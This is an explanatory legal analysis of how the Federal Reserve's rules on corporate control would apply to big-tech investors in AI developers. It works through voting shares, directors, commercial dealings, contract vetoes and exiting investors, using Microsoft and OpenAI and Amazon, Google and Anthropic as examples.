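Directors matter because they make a company's strategic decisions, and because the statute treats control over the election of most directors as control of the company. The Federal Reserve Board thought that a quarter of the seats together with a material block of votes was generally enough for a controlling influence. In its earlier practice it had often limited an investor with more than 10 percent of the votes to one or two directors, however large the company's board. The new rule allows three directors on a board of 16 but only one on a board of seven.

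The presumption about blocking decisions covers boards on which a supermajority requirement or an individual veto gives a minority unusual power. Suppose a developer's board could approve a new model's release only by unanimous vote, and an investor with 6 percent of the votes had one director. That director could block any release, even though the investor had far less than a quarter of the board seats. Under the bank test, the Federal Reserve Board would presume control if it regarded model releases as major operational or policy decisions, which is hard to doubt for a company whose main product is the model.

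The rules treat chairs and committees specially because some directors have more power than others. A chair may set the agenda, and a committee that can bind the company acts almost as the full board on the matters it decides. Commenters argued that the chair should matter less where a company has many independent directors, and that the limit for committees should be half the seats. The Board answered that such distinctions would complicate the rule, and that an investor might be presumed to have control because other directors had changed. Committees that only advise do not count. One seat on a three-member committee with power to approve model releases would exceed the limit, but one seat on a four-member committee would not, because the presumption requires more than a quarter of the seats.

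A shared senior manager is someone who works for the investor, or sits on its board, and also takes part in major policymaking at the other company in a role other than director. Whether someone qualifies depends on what they do, whatever their title. The Board is concerned about officers because they put policy into practice, make the smaller decisions this requires and advise the company's directors on the larger ones. Junior staff do not count, so a cloud supplier could second a dozen junior engineers to a developer without triggering this presumption. A seconded head of safety who decided whether models were ready for release probably would count.

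The Board also had to decide who counts as an investor's representative on a company's board. The 2019 draft included the investor's agents and the immediate families of its directors and employees, and commenters complained that a large company could not keep track of all those relatives. The final rule covers anyone who represents the investor's interests through service on the board. Its examples are the investor's officers, employees and directors, anyone who held those positions in the previous two years, and anyone the investor nominated or proposed, including outsiders.

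Board observers fall outside this definition because they do not serve as directors. The draft had said so expressly. Observers do not count toward the number of board seats, but the Board may still consider their role along with the other facts of a case.

Some kinds of pressure do not raise a presumption of control. The Board used to object if an investor with 10 percent asked other shareholders for proxies on any issue, or threatened to sell its shares unless the company did as it wished. The final rule does not presume control in either case. An investor in an AI developer could therefore campaign for a shareholder resolution requiring outside tests before each release, and say it would sell if the resolution failed, without triggering a presumption under the bank rules. A campaign to replace a quarter of the directors would trigger one if the investor had 10 percent of a voting class.

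An investor is presumed not to have control if it holds less than 10 percent of every voting class and has none of the relationships that raise a presumption of control. This extends the statute's presumption, which stops at 5 percent. The Board said that in its experience investors of this size rarely have a controlling influence without one of those relationships. Some commenters wanted the same protection for every investor that triggers no presumption of control, up to 25 percent, but the Board thought this went well beyond both the statute and its experience. An investor with 18 percent and no director, for example, is presumed neither to have control nor to lack it.

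### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was disclosed as about 27 percent in October 2025, but to decide whether Microsoft has control under the bank test, an examiner would also need to know how much of the stake carries votes. If the whole stake carries votes, that alone would give Microsoft control, even if it had no director and another shareholder chose the entire board, because the Act allows more than one controller.

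If none of Microsoft's stake carried votes, or could gain them outside the four permitted kinds of transfer, Microsoft would have no voting securities and 27 percent of total equity. That is less than a third, so the Board would presume that Microsoft did not have control unless some other presumption applied. If instead Microsoft had 16 percent of the votes and the rest of its stake was nonvoting, 27 percent of the equity would have been enough for a presumption of control under the 2008 policy and the 2019 draft. Under the final rule it is not, and the examiner would also ask whether a Microsoft representative chaired OpenAI's board, whether a Microsoft employee was among its senior managers, and how much business the two companies did with each other.

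Microsoft's 27 percent may also need adjusting. Companies often quote diluted percentages, which assume that every holder has converted its options and other rights into shares. The bank rule generally assumes this only for the investor in question. If 10 of every 100 diluted shares were other holders' unexercised rights, Microsoft would have 27 of 90 shares, or 30 percent, and if 19 were, it would have 27 of 81, or a third.

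Issuing new shares reduces the percentage held by investors who don't buy any. If OpenAI issued shares to newer investors such as Amazon and Nvidia equal to a little over 8 percent of the existing ones, and Microsoft bought none, Microsoft's stake would fall from 27 percent to slightly less than 25. Microsoft would then be below the automatic threshold without having sold any shares, although a special rule for companies that had control in the previous two years could still apply.

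### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 and amended it in November, two days before listing. The amended filing listed Amazon as owning 14.7 percent of all Anthropic's shares and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reported that Amazon holds 1.92 billion shares and Google 1.79 billion. Anthropic then enlarged the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares, so the final percentages are slightly lower.

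Amazon also has convertible notes, loans that it can exchange for shares. If it converted all of them, it would have about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8 percent of the company, Asianet Newsable reported. That figure adds only Amazon's new shares to the total, as the bank rule requires. Financial Express puts Amazon at close to 11 percent on a fully diluted basis. The examiner would use 23.8 percent as a good approximation of Amazon's share of total equity, since Class A and Class N are both common stock. To reach one third, Amazon would need more than 2 billion additional new shares, worth over $170 billion at the listing price of $83. It has committed to invest up to $20 billion more, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), so it is far from triggering the equity presumption.

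Amazon's and Google's votes are harder to count. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports from the filing that Class N shares vote only where the law requires it, which fits the definition of nonvoting securities. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that Class N shares generally convert into Class A shares, with one vote each, when their holder transfers them to an unaffiliated third party. This satisfies the first half of the bank rule's transfer exception, because the shares cannot gain votes while Amazon or Google holds them. It does not satisfy the second half, because the third party could be a single buyer taking the whole stake. Unless Anthropic's charter limits such sales more tightly, an examiner would count the Class N shares as Class A.

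The percentages in the amended filing imply about 7.4 billion Class A shares. Adding Amazon's 1.92 billion shares to that total would give Amazon roughly 20 percent of the class, and the same calculation for Google gives roughly 19 percent. Both would be over the 15 percent threshold, at which one shared senior manager is enough for a presumption of control and the limits on commercial dealings are tightest. If the examiner also counted Amazon's notes, Amazon would have about 32 percent of Class A and would automatically control Anthropic.

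Whether to count the notes depends on an ownership cap. Infobae reports that Amazon has a cap of 12 percent and "has elected not to waive" it, while Google's cap is 14.99 percent. The wording suggests that Amazon could waive its cap. The bank rule counts every share that an investor could acquire, so a cap that Amazon can waive would probably not exclude the notes. The case for excluding them, which would keep Amazon at roughly 20 percent, would be stronger if only Anthropic could waive the cap.

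The founders' voting majority would not reduce these figures. It leaves a fifth of Class A with only about a tenth of the general vote, but the examiner uses the higher of the share count and the vote count, and the founders' single Class F share hardly affects the share count. The bank arithmetic clearly overstates what Amazon could achieve at a shareholder meeting today. It would be more accurate if the founders' share lapsed, which under the final prospectus can happen once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days and a further 450 days have passed. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that Class A holders would then decide general questions and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely.

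A fairly small change to the share terms would remove most of the problem. If Class N shares could gain votes only after the four permitted kinds of transfer, Amazon and Google would have no voting securities under the rule. They would keep their full economic stake and give up only the chance to sell a large voting block to one buyer. Even without that change, the Board could decide that the shares should not be counted, since the rule lets it depart from the usual method based on the facts of a case, though the rule describes that power as one for rare circumstances.

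Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's seven-member board. If it held roughly 20 percent of Class A shares as the bank rules count them, two directors would raise a presumption of control, but one would not. If the Class N shares carried the right to elect even one director, they would become voting securities. Amazon owns 33.9 percent of that class and Google 31.6 percent, so both would then be over the 25 percent line for control.

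## Weighing commercial dealings and contract rights

An investor that also does business with a company can put pressure on it without going through a shareholder meeting or the board. The Federal Reserve Board therefore presumes control when a fairly small block of votes comes with enough trade between the two companies. The more votes the investor has, the less trade it takes:

- from 5 percent of any class of voting securities, dealings worth 10 percent or more of the target's yearly revenues or expenses;
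- from 10 percent, dealings worth 5 percent or more;
- from 15 percent, dealings worth 2 percent or more.

The Board also presumes control if an investor has at least 10 percent of the votes and any of its dealings with the company, however small, are not on market terms. As with shares and board seats, applying these presumptions to AI developers is only an illustration.

### Measuring the business

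The examiner takes the target's revenues and expenses from its consolidated income statement for the last full financial year. Revenue means gross income, before costs. The examiner then adds up all the business that the investor and its subsidiaries do with the target and its subsidiaries. Suppose a cloud company with 6 percent of a developer's votes sells it compute worth 7 percent of its expenses, advertising worth 3 percent and office software worth 1 percent. No single contract reaches 10 percent, but together they total 11 percent, so the Board would presume control.

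A joint venture that the investor and the developer both control counts as the investor's in weighing the dealings between them. If the investor is a cloud company that builds a data center with the developer through such a venture, the rent the developer pays the venture counts as business with the cloud company.

The Federal Reserve based the presumption about market terms on the idea that an investor able to get terms the market would not offer probably already has considerable influence. That makes sense if a developer overpays its investor for compute, but less so if the investor gives the developer a discount, which the presumption's wording also covers.

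The rule does not define market terms. Davis Polk's *Comment Letter on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019) suggested borrowing a definition from another banking law, based on whether the terms are comparable to those between unaffiliated companies. For compute, the comparison would have to account for contract length. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and it cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). An examiner who compared a ten-year contract with short-term prices could mistake an ordinary long-term price for a favour.

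### The dispute over the thresholds

Before 2020 the Federal Reserve Board decided case by case how much business an investor could do with its target. The law firm Davis Polk knew of limits of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent of the target's revenues. It also knew of an investor that could make only a single $500,000 deposit, and of cases with no numerical limit. Randal Quarles, then the Board's vice chairman for supervision, said that predicting the outcome took "supplication to a small handful of people who have spent a long apprenticeship" in the subject.

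Davis Polk welcomed published thresholds but thought these were far too low. It called the design a see-saw because an investor has to cut its trade with the company as its votes rise. This is awkward for strategic investors, which buy shares in a company because they want to work with it. The firm proposed thresholds of about 50 percent of the target's revenues for investors with 5 to 10 percent of the votes, a third for those with 10 to 15 percent, and 25 percent for those above 15 percent. It argued that if 24.99 percent of the votes does not amount to control, business worth a little over 2 percent of revenues can hardly make the difference.

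That argument is weaker than it looks, because every presumption in the rule combines facts that would not be enough separately. But the firm was right that the statute contains no such figures. The Board defended them mainly as reasonable and generally consistent with its past practice, but Davis Polk's examples show that this practice had varied a lot.

Other commenters asked for exceptions for start-ups in their early years, for non-exclusive services that are available from other providers, and for companies with a larger shareholder or trading partner than the investor. The Board refused them all because they would complicate the rule. It added that, under an exception based on larger shareholders, an investor could come under a presumption because other people had sold their shares.

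According to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions about Regulation Y*, staff may recommend against finding that an asset manager outside a banking group controls a bank, even if the manager does more business with the bank than the presumptions of control allow. In return, the manager has to accept stricter limits on matters such as directors and proxy campaigns.

Some commenters made the more basic objection that the draft confused influence over a business relationship with influence over the company's management and policies. For example, a shareholder that supplies a private school's lunches may have a lot of say over the menu but none over what the school teaches. The Board answered that it had long considered business relationships an important way to exercise control. The two kinds of influence are harder to separate for a compute supplier, because how much capacity a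 developer can get, and when, affects which models it can train.

The Board gave way on one part of the draft, which had counted dealings that were large for the investor as well as those that were large for the target. A small data-center company with 6 percent of a developer's votes and half its own sales to that developer would have been presumed to have control, even if it supplied only 1 percent of what the developer bought. Davis Polk objected that such an investor depends on the developer, which if anything gives the developer influence over the investor. The final rule counts only dealings that are large for the target. The Board accepted that an investor's own dependence gives it a motive to interfere but not necessarily the means. The data-center company might badly want the developer to keep training larger models, but it would have little leverage over the developer.

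Davis Polk and others also wanted the Board to ignore the target's expenses. The firm accepted that a company earning more than half its revenue from its largest shareholder might reasonably be presumed to be under that shareholder's control, since the shareholder could take its business away. But a company that spends heavily with a shareholder can switch to another seller if others compete for its business. Some commenters acknowledged an exception for services that are hard to replace. The Board kept expenses in the test, reasoning that an investor can exploit a relationship that is a significant source of either revenue or expense for the target.

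Whether the objection is right depends on what the company buys. A school can change caterers over the summer if it is unhappy with the meals its shareholder provides, but it cannot move so easily if it rents its only building from the shareholder. A percentage of expenses counts both payments the same way.

Large AI developers seem to be somewhere between the two. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic pools chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and assigns work to wherever it is most productive. It can therefore probably replace some of its compute, at some cost, but a young laboratory with one supplier may not be able to. A test based only on revenues would also work badly for such a laboratory. If it had revenue of $20 million and a compute bill of $400 million, a $3 million consulting contract with its investor would count for more than the compute.

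A few commenters proposed dropping the numbers and presuming control only when an investor threatens to end or change its dealings in order to influence the company's management or policies. The Board declined to add even a separate presumption about threats, again to keep the rule simple, though it said threats could be relevant in a particular case. A better reason not to rely on threats alone is that a company that depends on its supplier may do what the supplier wants before anyone makes a threat. Georgetown's threats to cut off Basho's loan were powerful evidence in the Delaware case, but investors rarely leave such a clear record. In a bank case, the absence of threats could still help an investor rebut the presumption.

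The Board also kept some freedom to act outside the percentages, writing in footnote 35 of its explanation of the rule that it may raise concerns about business relationships of "special qualitative significance", such as those that are difficult to replace and necessary for core functions. This description covers the school's building, whatever the rent. It would also cover compute, which a developer needs to train and run its models, if the developer could not easily get it elsewhere. The footnote sets no minimum for trade or votes and does not specify how difficult replacement must be.

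### Applying the thresholds to Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). An examiner would use these figures now because 2025 is the last full financial year. The company has since published results for the first nine months of 2026, with revenue of $33.2 billion and operating expenses of $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile. The table shows the dollar thresholds based on these totals.

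| Investor's share of a voting class | Trade threshold | Expenses, 2025 | Revenues, 2025 | Expenses, January to September 2026 | Revenues, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent or more | 10 percent | $1.27 billion | $460 million | $3.45 billion | $3.32 billion |
| 10 percent or more | 5 percent | $630 million | $230 million | $1.73 billion | $1.66 billion |
| 15 percent or more | 2 percent | $250 million | $92 million | $690 million | $665 million |

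The thresholds for all of 2026 will be higher. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss in that quarter. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its expenses for the year will be about $52 billion, and the three expense thresholds will be roughly $5.2 billion, $2.6 billion and $1 billion. For a company growing this fast, the choice of year can change the result. A supplier that sold Anthropic $1.3 billion of compute in 2025 would be over the 10 percent line for that year, but the same sales would be less than 3 percent of expenses in 2026. Commenters asked the Board to measure trade over two or three years, but it kept to one.

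The examiner would also have to decide what counts as an expense. According to Observer, Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $42 billion, far more than its operating loss, because it included a $34 billion accounting charge related to fundraising. The rule uses the ordinary accounting meaning of expenses, and an examiner would probably leave this charge out, since it reflects a change in the value of Anthropic's obligations to investors and involved no spending. The equivalent charge for the first nine months of 2026 was $94.3 billion, and counting it would raise the expense thresholds almost fourfold.

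Based on the 2025 figures, an investor with 15 percent of the votes would reach the expense threshold by supplying 3.5 percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, while an investor with 5 percent of the votes would have to supply about 17 percent. If an examiner counted the Class N shares as Class A, as their reported terms suggest, Amazon would have roughly 20 percent of the class and Google roughly 19 percent, so the lower threshold would apply to both.

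Amazon would almost certainly exceed a threshold of 2 percent of Anthropic's expenses. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036 and at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The Amazon contract averages about $11 billion a year, so Anthropic would have to spend more than $550 billion a year for it to fall below 2 percent.

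A test based only on revenues might well produce the same result, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. The Hindustan Times reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through these resales, up from 11 percent in 2023. The largest of the three must therefore account for at least 16 percent, above every threshold in the rule. Under Davis Polk's proposal, an investor with more than 15 percent of the votes would need to account for about 25 percent of revenue. One of the three would reach that if it brought in slightly more than half of the resale revenue.

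The trade presumption depends on holding voting securities. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of Class N shares are "primarily strategic business partners", the companies whose dealings the trade test is meant to cover. If Anthropic changed the terms so that Class N shares no longer counted as voting securities, Amazon and Google could have none, and their existing contracts would not trigger the presumption. If the terms stayed the same, the two companies could still try to rebut the presumption by pointing to the founders' majority of the votes and the trust's power to choose most of the directors. Those facts should help them but would not be decisive, since a company can have several controllers.

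### Contract terms that limit the managers

An investor that does business with a company has reason to expect its cooperation, but a contract can also give the investor the right to block the company's decisions. The Board presumes control if an investor has at least 5 percent of any class of voting securities and a limiting contractual right, which is one that would let it significantly restrict the target's discretion over operational and policy decisions. The draft definition said "major" decisions, but the final one omits that word. The presumption applies even if the investor has never used the right.

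The rule gives two lists of examples, neither of them complete. Rights on the first list, which may limit the target too much, include power over:

- entering new lines of business, or dropping or substantially changing existing ones;
- hiring, dismissing or paying senior managers;
- mergers, and the sale of subsidiaries or assets;
- investments and spending, and how the target uses the investor's money;
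- issuing shares that rank below the investor's, or taking on debt;
- meeting a financial target, such as a ratio of debt to equity.

The second list contains rights that generally do not indicate control. An investor may require the company to consult it at reasonable intervals, to report important events, to obey the law and to supply the information that ordinary shareholders get. It may also veto new shares that rank above its own.

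By analogy, a veto over a developer's release of a model would be a limiting right, while a right to be consulted before the release would probably not be. A term that forbade the developer to change its safety framework without the investor's consent would probably also be a limiting right, because the Board said that a restriction on materially altering a company's policies or procedures would generally qualify. Such a term could make the developer more cautious, but the test depends on who can restrict the decision, not on whether the restriction is wise.

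Banks' parent companies are limited in the businesses they can own, and some require the companies they invest in to obey the same limits. According to the staff answers, this requirement is generally a limiting right, because it can keep the company out of new lines of business. Staff generally do not treat a reasonable, non-punitive right to reduce or redeem the investment if the company breaks the limits as a limiting right. An investor in an AI developer could likewise ask for a right to withdraw its money if the developer abandoned its safety framework, without gaining a right to block the change.

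Some rights are hard to place on either list. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity, NDTV Profit reports. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The rule mentions financial targets, but a condition on new money is weaker than a promise to meet a target, because Anthropic may miss a milestone and lose an instalment without breaking its contract.

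The influence an investor gains by paying in instalments depends on how badly the company needs the money. Basho could not make its payroll without Georgetown's next instalment. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to CNN Chile, against $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due over the following year. A $5 billion instalment gives Amazon some influence over Anthropic, but much less than Georgetown had over Basho.

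*Basho* also shows a weakness in the second list. Georgetown's most useful right was its veto over new shares of equal or higher rank. The bank rule treats a veto over higher-ranking shares as generally harmless, which is fair for a healthy company but not for one as short of money as Basho.

The Board also did not settle how to treat a veto that several investors hold together, such as a requirement that most of the preferred shareholders consent to an action. When commenters asked about this, the Board told companies to bring their questions to its staff.

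Commenters were particularly worried that the limits on borrowing, dividends and asset sales in ordinary loan agreements could prevent a bank from lending to a company in which its affiliate had invested. They suggested excluding market-standard terms where there are several lenders and the investor has less than 15 percent of the votes. The Board made no exception. According to the staff answers, a right gives its holder the same influence whatever document contains it, so a loan covenant that meets the definition of a limiting contractual right counts as one.

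The 5 percent minimum protects ordinary lenders. The Board recognises that restrictive terms are normal in loans and service contracts, and it is concerned about such terms when they are combined with a material block of votes. A lender with no shares can therefore have a long list of vetoes without any presumption of control, while a single veto can trigger the presumption for a lender that also has 6 percent of the votes. Another exception covers agreements to merge or to buy a controlling stake, if the parties expect to close within a year. It lets a buyer use such terms to keep the target operating normally or to make sure the deal goes through.

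### Control without any shares

The presumption based on total equity requires a company to own shares, though they need not carry votes. Two other presumptions apply even to a company that owns no shares. One covers management agreements, under which a company directs, or has significant influence or discretion over, another's general management, overall operations, or core business or policy decisions. The usual examples are the general partner of a partnership, the managing member of a limited liability company, and a trustee. This presumption requires no shares because the agreement itself gives the company the power to run the business. For example, a company that owned no part of a hotel but had a contract to choose its staff, prices and suppliers would be presumed to control it.

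The boundary between a management agreement and a limiting contractual right is not sharp. Suppose a compute supplier with no shares has a contractual veto over every model a developer releases. If the veto is only a limiting right, it does not count towards control, because the supplier has less than 5 percent of the votes. If it gives the supplier significant influence over the developer's core business decisions, the wording of the management presumption could cover it even though the supplier has no votes. The Board's wish to leave ordinary commercial terms alone favours reading the presumption narrowly, but a veto over a developer's main product is hardly an ordinary supply term.

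The accounting presumption can also apply to an investor that holds no shares. It applies when the investor's consolidated accounts include the other company, and in most cases the investor has a majority of the votes. The harder cases involve a variable interest entity, the accounting term for a company that another can control by means other than votes. An investor must consolidate such a company if it controls the company by contract, or if it has both significant economic exposure to the company and power over the activities that most affect the company's economic performance.

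Davis Polk wanted an exception for variable interest entities because it understood that consolidation could rest on something other than actual control. Other commenters objected that a separate body writes the accounting standards for its own purposes and can change them. The Board kept the presumption of control because an investor that consolidates such an entity must have substantial ability to direct it, and would often have a management agreement too. A cloud company could be presumed to control a laboratory if it bore most of the laboratory's losses through loans and a contract let it choose which models the laboratory trained, even if it owned no shares.

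An ordinary supplier has neither kind of power, and unless it also owns shares, it triggers none of the presumptions, however much it sells. Even a supplier that buys some shares may stay well below the 5 percent minimum. According to Observer, AMD is to sell Anthropic more than $20 billion of processors and servers and may buy up to $5 billion of its stock. If Anthropic's Class A stock has about 7.4 billion shares, $5 billion would buy less than 1 percent of the class at the listing price, while 5 percent would cost about $31 billion. Observer also reports about $161.2 billion of largely non-cancelable equipment leases related to Broadcom. Those would not trigger a trade presumption either, if Broadcom's stake stayed under 5 percent.

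The statute still allows the Board to find, based on the facts of a case, that a supplier without shares has a controlling influence. But the Board would need evidence to overcome the statutory presumption against control for companies with less than 5 percent of the votes, and it does not generally expect to find control outside its own presumptions.

Suppose a laboratory gets 80 percent of its compute from a supplier that owns none of its shares and can suspend service at 30 days' notice. The supplier tells the laboratory to release a new model in time for the supplier's annual conference. The laboratory had planned another two months of safety tests, but it complies. Neither the percentages in the rule nor its list of limiting rights covers this. The Board would still have a good case for finding control, because the supplier used a service that the laboratory could not replace to change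 an important decision. If the supplier had said nothing and the laboratory had hurried the release to please it, the Board would have little evidence except the dependence itself. Footnote 35 allows the Board to raise that concern and refers to historical precedent, but it cites no case in which dependence alone was enough.

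## Judging whether an investor that has left still has control

A company that sells its shares in an AI developer may still influence it, for example because the developer runs on the company's servers or because the company hired the developer's managers. The Federal Reserve Board has dealt with the same problem at banks, and is stricter with a company giving up control than with one buying a minority stake for the first time. Applying the Board's rules to AI developers is again only an illustration.

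The Federal Reserve reasoned in 2020 that a company that has controlled another may be able to exert a controlling influence even after selling a large part of its stake. The Board cited *American Gas and Electric v. SEC* (1943), in which a federal appeals court applied the law on utility holding companies. The court held that influence exercised "for so long and so extensively" is "not severed instantaneously, sharply and completely", especially when the former controller keeps some powers of voting, consultation and influence. Because the court was describing an owner that had kept some powers, the decision is better authority for a strict rule on partial exits than for suspicion of an owner that has sold everything.

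Suppose a vet owns a practice, hires two younger vets to run it and later sells them 80 percent. They will probably still phone her before they buy a new scanner, although she has only a fifth of the votes and cannot refuse. They wouldn't phone a stranger who had bought the same 20 percent. After a few years the two partners will have hired their own staff and got used to deciding alone, which is a reason to end the stricter treatment at some point.

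### The two-year presumption

Under the 2020 rule, the Board presumes that a company still controls another if it had control at any time in the previous two years and still holds 15 percent or more of any class of voting securities. A former owner that had sold down to 18 percent of a developer would have to prove that it no longer had control, whereas a newcomer that bought 18 percent and had no other tie to the developer would not be presumed either to have control or to lack it.

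The presumption applies even if the investor has sold no shares. If Microsoft's stake in OpenAI carried full voting rights and new share issues diluted it from 27 percent to just under 25 percent, the Board would continue to presume control for two years.

The presumption does not apply if someone unconnected with the former owner controls at least half of the company's voting securities. In reply to a commenter, the Board said this means at least half of every class, not only the class the former owner is selling. At Anthropic, for example, the co-founders have a majority of the general vote but not half of Class A. If Amazon had once controlled Anthropic and had sold down to 16 percent of Class A, the founders' majority would not exempt Amazon from the presumption. Amazon could still cite that majority as evidence to rebut the presumption.

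The Board also generally does not apply the presumption when a company sells a subsidiary and takes shares in the buyer as payment. Suppose a cloud company sells a laboratory it owns outright to a larger developer for 17 percent of the developer's shares. The cloud company used to control the laboratory but never controlled the buyer, so an examiner would judge its stake in the buyer by the ordinary presumptions.

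Some commenters wanted a threshold above 15 percent, and others wanted no special rule for former owners. The Board kept the presumption, citing its own precedents and the case law. The presumption is crude, since it treats a former owner whose appointees have all left the same as one that chose the entire executive team. But a former owner can rebut it with evidence about its appointees, and it can collect that evidence more easily than the Board can.

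A more serious weakness of the 15 percent threshold is that a former owner that keeps 14.9 percent is outside the presumption, however recent and complete its control was. The other presumptions apply to it as they would to any other investor of that size.

### Debts and shared officers

Two older policy statements are broader and remain in effect except where the 2020 rule supersedes them. In 12 CFR 225.138, the Board warns that its normal rules and presumptions may not always be appropriate for a divestiture (the sale or other disposal of a controlling stake). In 12 CFR 225.139, it describes how it applied section 2(g)(3) of the Bank Holding Company Act, a provision Congress repealed in 1996.

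Section 2(g)(3) presumed that a seller still controlled the shares it had sold if the buyer owed the seller money or if certain directors or officers served both companies. The seller could rebut this presumption.

Suppose a cloud company sells its 30 percent of a developer to an investment fund and lends the fund the whole price. The fund now has the votes, but it may vote as the cloud company wishes in case it falls behind on the loan and needs more time to repay. Under the repealed section, the cloud company would have been presumed to still hold its 30 percent, which is over the automatic threshold for control. The same presumption would have applied if the fund had paid in cash but one of its directors had also been an officer of the cloud company.

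An examiner can no longer rely on that presumption but can still treat the loan as evidence. The Federal Reserve says the statement on section 2(g)(3) is still relevant because it reflects a longstanding position that a company ending its control must reduce its ties below the level allowed for a new investor. It is unclear how much of that position still applies to a former owner with less than 15 percent. The Board repeated the position in a footnote in 2020, but the presumptions it adopted that year contain nothing equivalent below 15 percent.

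### Directors and managers who stay

In 2012 ING, a Dutch financial group, sold its American online bank to Capital One for $6.2 billion in cash and up to 9.9 percent of Capital One's voting shares. ING asked the Federal Reserve Board to confirm that the deal would not give it control of Capital One. The Board agreed in a letter of February 14, which lists the ties that would remain and ING's commitments about them (Federal Reserve, 2012).

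ING could appoint one director to Capital One's board, which grew from nine members to ten to make room. That director had to resign within a year of the sale. ING also promised that its director would not chair the board or any committee, hold more than a quarter of a committee's seats, or sit on a committee that could make or block binding decisions by itself. No employee or representative of ING could become an officer or employee of Capital One.

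The one-year limit is stricter than anything in the current presumptions. Under the 2020 rule, an investor with 9.9 percent of the votes can have two directors on a board of ten indefinitely. But the two companies had agreed on the one-year limit themselves, and it is not a legal maximum under the letter. The Board noted that a minority investor should generally be able to have one director without gaining a controlling influence.

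General Electric (GE) gave up a much larger holding. In October 2015 it owned 84.6 percent of Synchrony, a credit card lender, and planned to let its shareholders swap GE shares for Synchrony shares. American Banker's *GE, Synchrony Detail Their Post-Breakup Plans* reported that the exchange was to finish by November 20. Because Synchrony owned a savings association, the Board acted under the Home Owners' Loan Act, which defines control in substantially the same way as bank law. The Board's October 14 order, printed in the Federal Reserve's *Legal Developments* (2015), approved Synchrony as an independent holding company. The Board did not have to rule on whether GE would keep a controlling influence, but it did consider how Synchrony would manage alone.

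Synchrony expected to replace five of its directors with independent ones. Its management would otherwise stay the same, and the Board was satisfied with the managers' experience. That is reasonable for a lender that needs people who know the business. But the people in charge after the exit had worked under GE, and an investor's influence can outlast its shareholding in this way.

Under the 2020 rule, an examiner considers jobs that a director left within the past two years, but not jobs that a senior manager left. If a cloud company's vice president resigned last month to join a developer's board, the examiner would count that seat as the cloud company's. If the same person resigned to become the developer's head of safety, with the final say on whether a model was ready for release, the examiner would not attribute the position to the cloud company.

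### Transition services

A company that has just left a larger group often can't do its own payroll or run its own computer systems. The former owner may agree to keep providing these transition services for a limited time. The 2020 rule has no presumption specifically about them. An examiner would count the payments as ordinary trade between the two companies and could consider the rest of the arrangement as part of the facts. The Board's earlier decisions, and the contracts behind them, give some idea of how it might consider such an arrangement.

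#### Length

Federal Reserve Board staff have accepted that an investor's control can end before its transition services do. Barclays cut its voting stake in Barclays Africa from 62.3 percent to 14.9 percent and asked the staff to confirm that it no longer had control. The reply from the Board's general counsel, Van Der Weide (2018), described transition services that Barclays was winding down and would eventually end. Staff would not recommend a finding of control if Barclays kept to the terms it had described, according to the Federal Reserve's *Bank Holding Companies/Savings and Loan Holding Companies/Change in Control* (2018). This was the staff's view, not a finding by the Board. Barclays (2018) announced that month that a British regulator had not objected when it stopped counting the African bank as part of its group for capital purposes, which is a separate question from control.

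The bank that ING sold to Capital One could use the ING name and lion logo for only a year, with a possible four-month extension. The Board relied on these limits when it found no controlling influence. The public letter omits how long the accounting and payroll services would last.

A service described as transitional can go on for years. Synchrony's *Transitional Services Agreement* (2014) mentions that Synchrony was still performing a service that GE's finance arm, GE Capital, owed to American Express under a transition agreement signed in March 2008, more than six years earlier. An examiner would therefore need to know when each service is due to end and whether the parties have already extended it.

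#### Price

The Board looks at whether dealings are on market terms, but the public letter on ING also leaves out what the sold bank would charge for its services. A market price may be hard to find, because nobody else sells access to the former owner's payroll system. Sellers often charge what the service costs them.

The presumption about market terms also covers discounts, so it could apply to a former owner that keeps 10 percent of the votes. Suppose a cloud company sells down to 12 percent of a developer and lets the developer use an internal tool for testing models for six more months at cost. If a commercial supplier would have charged more, the presumption could apply to the cloud company. That company may not want anything in return, but the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it until the six months are over.

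The date of the agreement can also make its terms less reliable as evidence. Synchrony signed the agreement on August 5, 2014, the day it completed its initial public offering. GE still owned about 84.9 percent of Synchrony afterwards (Synchrony, 2014). The terms were therefore agreed between a parent company and its subsidiary, and an examiner could not assume that an independent company would have accepted them.

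#### Scope

Most of the administrative services in the ING deal went from the sold bank to its former owner. The employees who did the accounting, tax and financial reporting for one of ING's holding companies had moved to Capital One with the bank, so ING needed their help for a while. Receiving such services gives a former owner little power over the company it has sold and, if anything, makes it dependent on that company.

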